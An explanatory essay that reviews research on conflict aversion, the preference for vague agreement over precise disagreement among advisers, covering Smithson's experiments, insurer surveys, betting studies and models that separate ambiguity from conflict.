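# Conflict aversion: preferring vague agreement to precise disagreement

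## Ambiguity, conflict and Smithson's 1999 experiments

Conflict aversion is the tendency to prefer advice from sources that agree on a vague estimate over advice from sources that give precise but contradictory estimates. Suppose two forecasters both tell you that a new medicine has between a 30% and a 70% chance of helping you. In a second pair, one forecaster says 30% and the other says 70%. Many people prefer the first pair, even though both pairs span the same range and there is no reason to trust any of the four forecasters more than the others.

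Michael Smithson, a psychologist at the Australian National University, named this preference in *Conflict aversion* (1999) and tested it in three studies. The paper appeared in *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes* (volume 79, issue 3, pages 179–198), though some citations wrongly place it in the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making*.

Conflict here means disagreement between sources, and the listener may have no stake in it beyond needing an answer. The name can mislead because, in everyday speech, a conflict-averse person is someone who avoids quarrels. Psychologists also speak of conflict when a person struggles to choose between similar options. Pushkarskaya, Smithson and colleagues (2015) point out in *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict* that more mental effort can often settle that kind of conflict. It won't help with the forecasters,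 because only further information about them or the medicine could show you which one to believe.

### Three states of information

Decision researchers use the word *risk* for uncertainty about an outcome whose probability people know and agree on. A coin toss is the usual example. *Ambiguity* is vagueness about the probability itself, and *conflict* is disagreement between sources about it. With two forecasters, the three look like this:

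| | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 50% | 50% |
| Ambiguity | 30–70% | 30–70% |
| Conflict | 30% | 70% |

Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, distinguish ambiguity from conflict using a central probability *p* and a distance *r* on either side of it. Under ambiguity, the true probability lies anywhere from *p* − *r* to *p* + *r*, while under conflict it is either *p* − *r* or *p* + *r*. For the forecasters, *p* is 50% and *r* is 20 percentage points.

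Smithson (2015) gives a simpler test in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*. One message is enough to create ambiguity, while conflict needs at least two. The messages need not be about probabilities. *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, a 2018 paper on climate projections, illustrates the same contrast with snowfall. An expert who expects one to three inches is imprecise, but if one expert expects one inch and another expects three, they are in conflict.

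The ambiguous pair and the conflicting pair carry the same information in the sense that they share their lowest figure, highest figure and midpoint. Someone who gives the two conflicting forecasters equal weight arrives at an average chance of 50%, as does someone who spreads belief evenly over the agreed range. A bet that pays $100 if the medicine works therefore has an expected value of $50 either way. In *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019) give the example of rain, where two forecasters who agree on a probability between 0.3 and 0.5 can represent as much uncertainty as one who says 0.3 and another who says 0.5.

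The equivalence has limits, though. The conflicting pair gives only two possible probabilities, neither of them 50%, while both members of the ambiguous pair allow anything between those two, including 50%. On the equal-weight and even-spread assumptions above, the standard deviation of the probability is 20 points for the conflicting pair and about 11.5 for the ambiguous one. This difference doesn't affect a single bet, because the chance of winning depends only on the average probability. It would matter to someone who bet many times on the same unknown probability, because a wrong guess about it would cost them repeatedly.

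The usual ways of combining expert opinion can make conflict indistinguishable from risk or ambiguity. Gajdos and Vergnaud (2009), in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, imagine a company that consults two climate experts before investing in a ski resort. If the company averages the experts' point estimates of how often winters will be snowy, estimates of one quarter and three quarters give the same result as two estimates of one half, so conflict looks like risk. If the company instead reports the interval that covers both estimates, it preserves the spread, but the result is the same as if both experts had said "between one quarter and three quarters", so conflict looks like ambiguity.

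That matters because people care whether they face ambiguity or conflict. In *Conflict and Ambiguity* (Smithson, 2013), 60% of 395 adults said that two conflicting point forecasts left them more uncertain than two identical ranges with those points as endpoints.

### Ellsberg's urns, and what they left out

The study of ambiguity began with a puzzle in Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on within either urn, but most would rather bet on red from Urn II than from Urn I, and they prefer Urn II for black as well. No assignment of probabilities fits both choices. The chances of red and black in each urn add up to 100%, so if red is likelier in Urn II, black must be likelier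 in Urn I, and a bet on black should go there. People are avoiding the unknown proportion itself, and this preference for a known probability over a vague one is called ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg gathered these answers informally rather than in a controlled experiment, but a number of the people he questioned stuck to their choices after he showed them the inconsistency. One of them was L. J. Savage, the statistician whose axioms of rational choice they were violating. In Ellsberg's summary, many people don't expect the worst, but they act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat likelier than their own best estimates imply.

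An urn with an unknown mix is a case of missing information, with no disagreement between sources. Ellsberg defined ambiguity much more broadly than his urn example suggests, making it depend on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of a person's information. He wrote that ambiguity could be high despite plentiful information, "particularly where there is conflicting opinion and evidence". He also suggested looking for it wherever people's expectations differ widely. Both pairs of forecasters are ambiguous by that definition, and it does not imply that people should react to them differently.

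Most later experimenters tested only the vague half of the definition. They told people that a probability lay in some range, or told them nothing about it, and measured how far people would go to avoid the vagueness. Pushkarskaya and colleagues credit the psychologists Budescu and Wallsten with noticing the mismatch between the definition and the experiments. Budescu and Wallsten also suggested that people process vague and conflicting information differently. The urn experiments couldn't settle this because they didn't include anyone who disagreed.

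Researchers still use the term *ambiguity* differently. Cabantous and colleagues keep Ellsberg's broad sense and distinguish "imprecise ambiguity" from "conflict ambiguity". Smithson uses *ambiguity* only for vagueness and treats conflict as separate, which makes it possible to ask whether people prefer one to the other.

### The three studies

Smithson hypothesized that people would generally like conflicting messages less than ambiguous but agreeing ones. He also hypothesized that they would find conflicting sources less credible, meaning less trustworthy and competent.

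For the comparison to be fair, the sources had to be equally believable at the start. Otherwise, a listener could settle the disagreement by following the more believable one. The messages also had to be equally informative, or a preference for the agreeing pair might just be a preference for knowing more. Gajdos and Vergnaud describe the participants as students and the materials as verbal statements. Later experiments used percentages like those in the forecaster example.

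The studies supported both hypotheses. The students preferred vague agreement to precise disagreement, and they judged the disagreeing sources less credible. Later experimenters have usually found the same preference.

Smithson compared conflict with ambiguity, not with known odds, but researchers have since used his term for both comparisons. Pushkarskaya and colleagues, for example, scored a person's conflict aversion by how much less often that person bet under conflict than when the odds were known. Someone could avoid conflict by that measure but avoid ambiguity even more, and so not be conflict-averse in Smithson's 1999 sense. Smithson and colleagues also separate two signs of the aversion. People may prefer ambiguous sources to conflicting ones, or they may make more pessimistic estimates of the outcome after hearing from conflicting sources.

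In the second and third studies Smithson found that the preference depended heavily on what was at stake. When the uncertain outcome was a good one, the students showed marked conflict aversion. When it was a bad one, their choices split almost evenly between conflict and ambiguity. (An even split needn't mean indifference. It could come from people who hardly cared, or from two camps who cared in opposite directions.)

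The preference also depended on the probability of the outcome, and could reverse. Students preferred conflict when a bad outcome was very likely or a good one very unlikely. For example, suppose two doctors both give one treatment a 5–25% chance of success, while for another treatment one doctor says 5% and the other says 25%. Smithson's result implies that people would tend to prefer the second treatment. When the outlook is poor, people may like having at least one source who commits to the better figure, even though the vague range also includes it, but the pattern of choices doesn't establish this motive.

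Ambiguity aversion also weakens when the odds are poor. Pushkarskaya and colleagues cite experiments in which people did not necessarily avoid ambiguity once their average chance of winning fell below 35%. In *Conflictive Uncertainty*, Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025) used probabilities of 30% and 70%, partly to avoid the low probabilities at which people start to seek ambiguity. This can't fully explain Smithson's reversal, because his students were choosing between ambiguity and conflict. A growing preference for ambiguity would have drawn them towards the ambiguous sources, but they shifted towards the conflicting ones.

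The students' ratings of the sources' credibility showed no detectable framing effects of this kind, whether the outcome was good or bad, likely or unlikely. This seems to me the most informative result in the paper, because it separates what people think of disagreeing experts from what they choose to do about them.

If low credibility alone drove the choices, students who distrusted disagreeing sources should have avoided them in every frame, but they didn't. Either something else outweighed the distrust when the outlook was poor, or the distrust influenced the choice less than it appears to when the outcome is good.

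In the third study, Smithson also tested whether identifying with one of the sources changed participants' preferences or credibility judgments. He found no evidence that it did.

Smithson proposed two explanations for conflict aversion, both meant to distinguish it from ambiguity aversion. The cognitive explanation is that people, as a rule of thumb, suspect that sources who disagree are not trustworthy or credible. The motivational explanation is that listeners must bear uncertainty whether or not their sources agree, but when the sources conflict, they must also disagree with at least one of them.

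## How strong the preference is, and when it disappears

Smithson's students said which pair of sources they preferred, but not how much they would give up to have it. Later researchers tried to measure that by asking people to set prices, place bets or choose between advisers. People usually choose ambiguity when they compare it directly with conflict, but the results vary much more when they judge each on its own, and they sometimes favor conflict.

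### What insurers charge

How much more insurers charge for a policy can show how strongly they dislike the information behind it. Cabantous (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, surveyed 78 members of the French Institute of Actuaries. They charged more when forecasts of a loss were vague than when they knew its probability, and more still when the forecasts conflicted. Actuaries price uncertain losses for a living, so inexperience can't fully explain conflict aversion.

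Cabantous and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2008 with 80 insurers in the United States, about two-thirds of them actuaries. Each imagined covering 1,000 homes against a hazard that would cost the company $100,000 for every home it severely damaged. Two modelling firms estimated the annual probability of damage, and the insurers named the lowest premium they would charge, before administrative costs. No real policies were at stake in either survey. These were the Americans' average premiums for a one-year policy:

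| Hazard | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5–2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% | Conflict compared with ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 | 8.3% lower |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 | 8.5% higher |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 | 13.9% higher |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 | 4.5% higher |

(The averages are geometric means, which stop a few very high premiums from dominating.)

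The increases for flood and hurricane, and the 4.5% increase overall, could all be chance. Only the fire difference was statistically significant, and only barely (p = 0.049), but it was in the opposite direction from what conflict aversion predicts. Annual premiums for 20-year policies followed the same pattern. Conflict raised the flood premium by 30.4% and lowered the fire premium by 29.4%, and again only the fire difference was significant (p = 0.013). Neither fire result is significant after a standard correction for the six comparisons (two policy lengths and three hazards), which requires a p-value below about 0.008.

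The survey could also have missed a real preference. Each insurer saw only one version of each hazard, so each average for a single hazard is based on 25 to 29 people. The medians differ more than the averages do. Across all three hazards, the median one-year premium was $1,500 under ambiguity and $1,925 under conflict. For flood, the median under conflict was $2,000, which is the expected claim per home if the more pessimistic firm is right.

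The insurers charged more for either kind of uncertainty than for an agreed 1%, by 25% under ambiguity and 30% under conflict. Some of that increase may reflect higher expected claims. An insurer who averaged 0.5% and 2% would get 1.25%, expect claims of $1,250 per home instead of $1,000, and could raise the premium by 25% without any aversion to uncertainty. Cabantous and colleagues subtracted expected claims from the premiums and still found a larger margin under uncertainty, but they put the average expected claim at $1,125, which is too low. This doesn't affect the comparison between ambiguity and conflict, because both have the same average.

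### When one expert is certain

Experiments in Paris and Rotterdam also used losses, and the students who took part sometimes seemed to prefer conflict to ambiguity. In Paris, 61 engineering students chose between a sure loss and a gamble that might cost them €1,000. Two experts estimated the chance of losing. They either agreed on a range 20 percentage points wide or disagreed, each giving one end of that range. The losses were hypothetical, and every student received a flat €10.

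The experimenters varied the sure loss to measure how bad each gamble seemed. They then worked out its matching probability, the known probability that a person finds exactly as attractive as the uncertain one. Greater aversion lowers the matching probability for gains and raises it for losses.

When the average estimate was a 10% chance of losing, the students treated the agreed range (ambiguity) like a known 19% chance and the conflicting estimates like a known 6% chance. They considered the gamble about as bad as a sure loss of €221 under ambiguity, €146 when the probability was known and €102 under conflict. Across all the probabilities tested, from 10% to 90%, the students were averse to ambiguity and neutral towards conflict.

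The experimenters explained this by proposing that people give extra weight to an expert who expresses certainty. If two estimates average 10% and are 20 points apart, one expert puts the chance of a loss at 20% and the other says it won't happen. At an average of 90%, one expert is sure the loss will happen, and in that case the Paris students treated conflict as worse than ambiguity. At the three probabilities in between, where neither expert was certain, the experimenters found no significant difference.

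The direct evidence for this explanation is weaker. In Rotterdam the experimenters also asked students to estimate the probability themselves. When one expert said 80% and the other 100%, the average answer was 91%, one point above the midpoint. When the experts said 0% and 20%, the students' estimates didn't differ detectably from 10%, even though the effects of conflict and ambiguity on their choices differed most in that case. If people do give more weight to an expert who sounds certain, experts have a reason to sound surer than they are.

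### Bets for real money

Pushkarskaya and colleagues paid people according to their choices, though they could not lose money. The study analysed data from 32 people, who each played 32 gambles of each kind in a brain scanner. Every gamble used a deck of 100 cards of three types. A player could take $3, or guess which type of card they would draw and win $10 if they were right.

Players always knew how many cards of the first type were in the deck, and the uncertainty was about the other two types. Under risk, the deck held equal numbers of those two. Under ambiguity, players learned only their combined total, and under conflict, they received two contradictory counts. After the scan, each player was paid for one randomly chosen gamble of each kind, and payments averaged $38.

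On average, people bet on the uncertain cards 5.4 times out of 32 under risk (known odds), 8.6 times under ambiguity and 4.4 times under conflict. They bet almost twice as often under ambiguity as under conflict, but they made only about one fewer bet under conflict than under risk. More than three-quarters of the gap between ambiguity and conflict came from their attraction to ambiguity.

Pushkarskaya and colleagues suggest two reasons for the attraction to ambiguous gambles. People often prefer ambiguity when they are unlikely to win, and the average chance of winning on the uncertain cards ran from 3% to 47%. The conflicting gambles may also have made the ambiguous ones look good by comparison.

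The design allows another possible reason for the preference, because the maximum number of cards of the type a player named differed between the two conditions. Suppose the two uncertain types made up six cards. Under ambiguity, all six could be the type the player named. Under conflict, the counts might be two and four, or the reverse, so at most four could be. A player who liked long shots would have had a reason to prefer ambiguity even if they didn't mind disagreement.

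People who avoided ambiguity didn't reliably avoid conflict too. The correlation between the two attitudes was 0.29 and not statistically significant. Only 30 people were left after the researchers excluded outliers, so the true correlation could easily be moderate or close to zero.

In the scans of those 30 people, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex fell as ambiguity increased, and activity in the left ventral striatum rose as conflict increased. This fits the idea that the brain processes ambiguity and conflict differently, but the sample is too small to establish it.

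### Choosing experts and forecasters

Smithson and colleagues had people choose between sources directly, as the 1999 studies did. In their first study, 470 North American adults imagined running an art gallery that had received two bequests of 20 works each and had room to hang only one bequest. A different pair of experts had checked each bequest for forgeries. An uncertain pair might agree that between 8 and 12 works were genuine, whereas in a pair that disagreed, one expert might say 8 and the other 12. In another version of the task, participants saw the experts' verdicts on every work. Both experts called a work "undetermined" if they were unsure about it, and they gave opposite verdicts if they disagreed. Participants received a flat fee, whatever they chose.

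Participants said which pair they would hire for future bequests. When given the summaries, they chose the ambiguous pair over the conflicting pair 65% of the time. That fell to 57% when they could see each verdict. Doubling the number of uncertain works from four to eight didn't strengthen the preference.

Participants preferred a pair of experts who agreed on every work to both the ambiguous and the conflicting experts. Against the agreeing pair, the ambiguous experts won 16% of choices in the summary version and 15% when participants saw each verdict, while the conflicting experts won 18% in both versions. So the same people who preferred ambiguity to conflict in a direct comparison showed no sign of liking conflict less when the alternative was full agreement. One possible reason is that full agreement was so attractive, winning more than four in five choices, that it left little room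 for a difference between the other two to show.

The second study used weather forecasts and again paid participants a flat fee. Smithson and colleagues analysed answers from 556 adults, who collected 12 forecasts from each of two companies and said which company they preferred. Some companies predicted either rain or sun every day. Others sometimes announced that they could give no clear forecast (ambiguous) or that their models disagreed (conflicting). The odds of choosing an ambiguous company over a conflicting one were 4.4 to 1, rising to 6.5 to 1 after participants saw the actual weather.

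In the art study, the 65% to 35% split gives odds of only 1.9 to 1, but these aren't directly comparable with the weather study's odds. The art figure is a simple ratio of choices, while the weather figure comes from a statistical model that estimates the odds for a typical participant. Such estimates tend to be more extreme than odds calculated from raw shares. The disagreement in the art study was also between two experts, while in the weather study it was between one company's own models, which customers may see as a defect in the product rather than a difference of opinion.

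### Side by side or one at a time

The art study raises the possibility that people object to conflict mainly when they can compare it with ambiguity. *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions* (Dan, Sanghvi and Levy, 2023) tested this with 240 online participants. Two sources described the chance of winning a lottery, and either agreed on a range (ambiguity) or contradicted each other (conflict). In some trials participants chose between a lottery and a sure $5, and in others between an ambiguous lottery and a conflicting one. The paper does not report whether participants received any winnings.

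Participants took the conflicting lotteries slightly more often than the ambiguous ones when the alternative was a sure $5, but they took the conflicting lottery only 22% of the time when choosing directly between the two. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, the published version of this research, also reports that attitudes toward conflict and ambiguity were indistinguishable when the alternative was a sure amount, but that participants were overwhelmingly averse to conflict in direct choices.

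Dan and colleagues' explanation is that people normally read a disagreement as a range. Someone who hears 25% from one doctor and 75% from another assumes the truth lies in between. When an ambiguous option is shown alongside the disagreement, it becomes obvious that the disagreeing sources are not describing a range.

In one study, 82.7% of participants reversed their preference, favouring conflict when the alternative was a sure $5 but ambiguity when they compared the two directly. That figure makes the change sound larger than it was, because even a slight lean towards conflict in the first kind of choice counted. Most people probably went from near-indifference to strong aversion to conflict.

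Other results suggest that people can dislike conflict even without comparing it directly with ambiguity. In the weather study, each participant saw only one kind of pairing. Those who compared a clear company with an ambiguous one favoured the clear company by 3.6 to 1, while those who compared it with a conflicting one favoured it by 6.7 to 1. Zhu and colleagues also tested separate groups and found that people reacted worse to conflict than to ambiguity. Pushkarskaya's gamblers never had to choose between an ambiguous deck and a conflicting one, but they saw both kinds in the same session, so their impression of one could have affected their reaction to the other.

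A side-by-side comparison makes the aversion stronger and more consistent, but doesn't seem to be necessary for it. Outside the laboratory, people seldom get to choose between experts who agree on a range and experts who disagree. A patient with two contradictory opinions usually has only those two, so the 22% figure could greatly overstate how much the contradiction would put that patient off.

### Gains, losses and probability

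The type of comparison doesn't fully explain when the preference disappears. Smithson's students also chose directly between the options, yet their preference for ambiguity largely disappeared when the outcomes were bad. Later results fit this pattern fairly well. Conflict aversion is clearest for things people want, such as genuine paintings and lottery winnings, and less consistent for insured damage and lost euros.

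But the later studies of losses also had people judge each gamble or policy separately, so it's hard to know how much the preference was weakened by the losses and how much by the lack of a direct comparison. The French actuaries fit neither explanation well, since they set prices for losses and still charged more for conflict.

Pushkarskaya's gamblers showed the preference with their own winnings at stake, so hypothetical stakes don't seem to be its cause. But we can't tell from one small experiment whether real money makes the preference stronger or weaker.

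The effect of probability is the least settled. Smithson's students tended to prefer conflict when a good outcome was very unlikely, but Pushkarskaya's gamblers, who mostly faced poor odds, strongly preferred ambiguity. In direct choices, Dan and colleagues' participants avoided conflict whatever the average chance of winning. When losses were very likely, Smithson's students tended to prefer conflict, while the Paris students tended to avoid it.

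The Paris result may depend less on the probability itself than on whether one expert claims to be certain. When the average estimate is near 0% or 100%, a 20-point disagreement can leave one expert claiming certainty, which can't happen when the estimates are 40% and 60%. An experiment that kept the average at 10% but had the experts say 5% and 15% would help separate these explanations.

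## Why disagreement puts people off, and whether it should

The best-tested explanation for conflict aversion is that people distrust sources that disagree with each other. Two others are that disagreement makes people expect worse outcomes, and that people dislike having to contradict somebody. Evidence for each explanation helps determine whether the aversion is reasonable, because avoiding unreliable advice makes more sense than avoiding an awkward feeling.

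### Distrust of the sources

Zhu and colleagues tested distrust in three experiments with adults in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the first, 100 people imagined buying a new medicine, taking a gamble, investing in a stock and buying headphones. Two online bloggers estimated how likely each choice was to turn out well. One group read that both bloggers said 30–70%, and a separate group read that one said 30% and the other 70%.

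Participants rated the bloggers' credibility at 41 out of 100 when the bloggers agreed and 24 when they disagreed. The average matching probability was 45% under ambiguity and 38% under conflict. The medians differed less. Under ambiguity the median was 47.5% for all four decisions, while under conflict it ranged from 40% for the medicine to 47.5% for the headphones. So some people disliked the conflict strongly, while many hardly minded it.

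In a statistical model, the bloggers' lower credibility accounted for a third of the effect of conflict on preferences. But people who disliked an option for some other reason might also have rated the bloggers less credible, so this result doesn't establish that distrust caused the reluctance.

The second experiment therefore varied the sources' credibility directly. Each of 195 people considered the medicine twice, once with agreeing sources and once with disagreeing ones. Some learned that the sources were doctors, some that they were politicians, and the rest learned nothing about their jobs.

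| Sources | Credibility under ambiguity | Credibility under conflict | Matching probability under ambiguity | Matching probability under conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 62 | 51 | 46% | 41% |
| No job given | 49 | 38 | 42% | 36% |
| Politicians | 41 | 26 | 36% | 31% |

Disagreement cost the doctors 11 points of credibility, about as much as it cost sources with no stated job.

We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much of the aversion distrust could explain. Doctors averaged 23 points more credibility than politicians, and their matching probabilities were 10 percentage points higher. Agreeing sources averaged 13 points more credibility than disagreeing ones, and their matching probabilities were 5 percentage points higher. In both comparisons, each extra point of credibility goes with a matching probability about 0.4 percentage points higher, which is what we would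 expect if distrust explained nearly all the aversion. But this assumes that the job labels affected people's interest in the medicine only through credibility. In Zhu and colleagues' own model, about 59% of the effect runs through credibility.

In the same experiment, 36% of people rated the disagreeing sources at least as credible as the agreeing ones, and they tended to be more trusting in general. Zhu and colleagues conclude that distrust drives the aversion only in the other 64%, because the paths through credibility were statistically significant only in that group. However, their direct comparison of the two groups found no significant difference. Matching probabilities are also better suited to comparing groups than to classifying individuals. Zhu's thesis on the same subject, *Decision making under conflictive uncertainty*, found that one-off measurements were unreliable for individuals,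 although group averages were consistent.

In the third experiment, 240 people first saw an agreeing pair of sources identified only by name, and then a disagreeing pair. Half learned immediately that the disagreeing sources were doctors. The others answered, learned that the sources were doctors, and answered again.

For people who learned about the credentials afterwards, the disagreeing pair's credibility rose from 39 to 55, level with the agreeing pair's 54. For those who learned about them immediately, the disagreeing pair scored 49, still below the agreeing pair's 54. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people struggle to take in the disagreement and the credentials at the same time.

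Preferences differed less between the two methods. Matching probabilities remained 2.3 percentage points lower under conflict than under ambiguity when people learned about the doctors afterwards, and 2.9 points lower when they learned immediately. Only the second gap was statistically significant, but the two were similar in size.

The agreeing sources in this experiment were never labeled, so the comparison was between doctors who disagreed and strangers who agreed. A credential can apparently make up for the credibility lost by disagreeing. But people may still find doctors less credible when they disagree, as they did in the second experiment, where both pairs were doctors.

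### What insurers blamed

Disagreement needn't be anyone's fault. *Why do scientists disagree?* lists incompetence, bias, different choices of method and irreducible uncertainty about the world among the possible causes, and notes that several can apply at once.

Cabantous and colleagues asked their American insurers how they explained the estimates they had received. The researchers expected them to blame disagreement on the modelling firms and vagueness on the difficulty of the task. These are the shares who agreed that at least one firm had not done its work very well:

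| Hazard | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5–2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 15% | 17% | 44% |
| Flood | 4% | 23% | 17% |
| Hurricane | 21% | 24% | 19% |

Disagreement drew more blame than vagueness only for fire. Insurers have extensive claims data on house fires, so they may expect competent firms to reach the same figure. When the firms disagreed about fire, 72% of insurers found something unusual in the estimates. For hurricanes, 46% did when the firms disagreed, and 52% did when both firms gave exactly 1%.

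The insurers also attributed disagreement, like vague estimates, to the difficulty of the task. All 29 who saw the firms disagree about floods called the estimate highly difficult to make. For fire, 68% said so when the firms disagreed and 69% when the estimates were vague.

Fire was also the hazard for which insurers charged less under conflict than under ambiguity, even though they blamed the firms more. Similarly, Smithson's students sometimes chose sources they considered less credible. The groups were small, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

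Distrust could still explain such reversals if it pushes people back towards their prior beliefs. Suppose that, before hearing from any sources, you would give any new treatment a 30% chance of working. In your final estimate, you give the sources 80% of the weight when they agree and 50% when they disagree, and you give your prior belief the rest. If the sources' estimates average 50%, your final estimate is 46% after agreement and 40% after disagreement, so you prefer agreement. If they average 15%, it is 18% after agreement and 22.5% after disagreement, so you prefer conflict.

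The weights here are invented, and none of these experiments tested the idea. It would explain why Smithson's students preferred conflict when a good outcome was unlikely, even though their distrust hadn't changed. It fits less well with Dan and colleagues' results, in which participants avoided conflict in direct choices whatever the average chance of winning.

### Pessimism

People might also avoid conflict because it makes them expect a worse outcome. In the art gallery study, Smithson and colleagues asked participants how many works in each collection were genuine. When the experts agreed on a number and participants saw only a summary, 72% of estimates matched that number.

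Ambiguity and conflict both made estimates lower than known odds did, with no clear difference between the two. Under both, many participants gave the lowest figure consistent with the experts' verdicts. When participants saw summaries, 30% of estimates were at that figure under ambiguity and 34% under conflict. When they saw the verdict on every work, the order reversed, with 49% under ambiguity and 44% under conflict. The weather study gave a similar result for sunny days, with 40% of estimates at the lowest figure for ambiguous companies and 36% for conflicting ones.

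Some of these low estimates may reflect caution more than pessimism. When participants could see each verdict, the lowest figure was the number of works that both experts called genuine. A curator who counted only those works would give that figure without expecting all the others to be forgeries.

Estimates helped predict which experts people chose, but they explained little of the preference for ambiguity over conflict. In Smithson and colleagues' model, the odds of choosing the ambiguous pair with summaries are about 2.5 to 1 before accounting for estimates, and about 2.7 to 1 for someone who gave both collections the same estimate. Participants gave their estimates after choosing which experts to hire, so some may have adjusted the estimates to justify the choice.

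### Having to contradict someone

Smithson's motivational explanation, that conflicting sources force people to disagree with at least one of them, has had the least direct testing.

There is some indirect support for the idea that people avoid disagreement to protect their relationships. *Disliking to disagree* (Hoffmann, Khalmetski and Le Quement, 2019) cites abundant experimental and field evidence that people dislike open disagreement, and models how this affects what they disclose to each other. But someone who privately doubts a forecaster in an online experiment has no relationship to protect.

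Smithson and colleagues mention the related possibility that people feel they must pick one of the conflicting estimates and choose the more cautious one to be safe. Their data give this little support, because participants chose the lowest figure about as often when the experts agreed on a range and there were no conflicting estimates to pick from.

People who read a disagreement as a range may not feel they have to take sides. Dan (2023) therefore advises communicators to say explicitly that one source or the other is correct.

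A study could isolate the social part by having a single forecaster say that the probability is either 30% or 70%. The listener would face the same two possibilities without having to contradict anyone. In 2015, Smithson knew of no study that had presented probabilities this way.

### Separate weights for ambiguity and conflict

Gajdos and Vergnaud proposed a mathematical model that measures the two aversions separately but doesn't explain their causes. In its simplest form, θ (theta) is a person's aversion to ambiguity and α (alpha) is their aversion to conflict. Both run from 0 (no aversion) to 1 (the person assumes the worst the sources allow).

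The person shrinks each source's range around its midpoint to a fraction θ of its width, then judges the bet by the lowest probability left. If both sources give a range of 0.3 to 0.7, each range becomes 0.5 − 0.2θ to 0.5 + 0.2θ, and the person values the bet as much as one with a known probability of 0.5 − 0.2θ.

The person then averages the two sources, giving a weight of (1 + α)/2 to the less favourable one and (1 − α)/2 to the other. Precise estimates of 30% and 70% have no range to shrink, so the result is:

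0.3 × (1 + α)/2 + 0.7 × (1 − α)/2 = 0.5 − 0.2α

The person prefers ambiguity whenever α is larger than θ. For example, the average matching probabilities in Zhu and colleagues' first experiment imply a θ of about 0.24 and an α of about 0.62. The average participant behaved as if they had narrowed the agreed range to 45–55% but given the more pessimistic of two disagreeing bloggers 81% of the weight. These figures are not measurements of any individual, and they depend on the choice of average. The medians for the medicine give a θ of about 0.13 and an α of 0.5.

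Under the first pair of weights, people would find complete ignorance about as attractive as the disagreement between 30% and 70%. Two bloggers who both said "anywhere from 0% to 100%" would also score 0.38 (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.24). Zhu and colleagues didn't test this case, and people might dislike such a wide range more than the model predicts.

With fixed weights, the model can't reproduce the reversals that Smithson found. If the estimates have midpoint *p* and lie a distance *r* on either side, a bet on a good outcome is worth *p* − *r*θ under ambiguity and *p* − *r*α under conflict. Someone whose α is larger than their θ therefore prefers ambiguity whatever the midpoint, and would also prefer it for losses, where the worst case is the highest probability. To fit the choices of Smithson's students, the weights would have to change with the odds and with what was at stake.

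Smithson also tested how well several models, including this one, predicted which pairs of ranges people would see as conflicting. In the study, 61.5% of participants saw more conflict when one expert's range lay inside the other's than when the two ranges partly overlapped, which none of the models predicted. One possible reason is that people also notice when experts disagree about how uncertain to be.

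### When the aversion makes sense

Suppose you must make a single bet, and you know that both pairs of forecasters are equally reliable and equally well informed. Giving each estimate equal weight results in a 50% chance for both pairs, so there is no good reason to pay more for a bet on which the forecasters agree. But people rarely know that much about their sources, and they can learn something from a disagreement.

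Two forecasters who both say 30–70% could both be right. If one says 30% and the other 70%, at least one is wrong or lacks evidence that the other has. But they don't necessarily know less than the pair who agree. Suppose two art experts give opposite verdicts on four paintings. Exactly one is wrong about each painting, so they make four mistakes between them. Two experts who admitted they were unsure about all four, and then guessed, would also make four mistakes on average. The experts who disagree are overconfident, which a client may reasonably want to avoid.

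Disagreement can also mean a wider spread of possibilities. The conflicting pair has three times the variance of the agreeing pair (0.04 against 0.013), but only if belief is spread evenly over the agreed range. A measure of ambiguity that Smithson uses depends only on the ends of the range and is 0.04 for both pairs.

Any extra variance matters only over repeated bets. Suppose a doctor gives the medicine to ten patients, who all have the same unknown chance of improving. Whether that chance is equally likely to be 30% or 70%, or equally likely to be anything from 30% to 70%, the doctor should expect five patients to improve. But the standard deviation is about 2.5 patients in the first case and 1.9 in the second. A doctor who wants to avoid very bad results therefore has a reason to prefer the agreed range.

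The wider spread is an advantage if you can investigate before deciding. Suppose a bet costs $50 and pays $100 if you win. If you could learn which forecaster was right, half the time you would find a 70% chance of winning and take the bet, with an expected gain of $20. The other half of the time you would decline it. The information is therefore worth $10 on average. If the probability were instead spread evenly across the range, learning its exact value would be worth only $5.

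Experts sometimes hide their differences, and the more often they do, the less others can learn from their agreement. John Beatty's *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) examines how a group of scientists set a maximum acceptable dose of radiation. Concerns about credibility and authority influenced how they balanced consensus against accurately reporting their disagreements. According to a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement*, one possible reason for masking disagreement is to protect the members' status as experts. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that this could work, since a vague range that everyone can sign damages credibility less than open disagreement does.

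Experts can also reach the same conclusion for incompatible reasons. Bommier, Fabre and colleagues call this spurious unanimity in *Disagreement Aversion* (2022). In their example, a project is worth 0 in bad conditions, 0.5 in neutral ones and 1 in good ones. One expert is certain that conditions will be neutral. The other rules out neutral conditions and considers bad and good ones equally likely. Both value the project at 0.5, even though they disagree about the probability of every outcome.

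Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that open disagreement among experts gives non-experts a positive reason to trust what the experts do agree on. If experts are willing to contradict each other in public, their consensus is less likely to be feigned.

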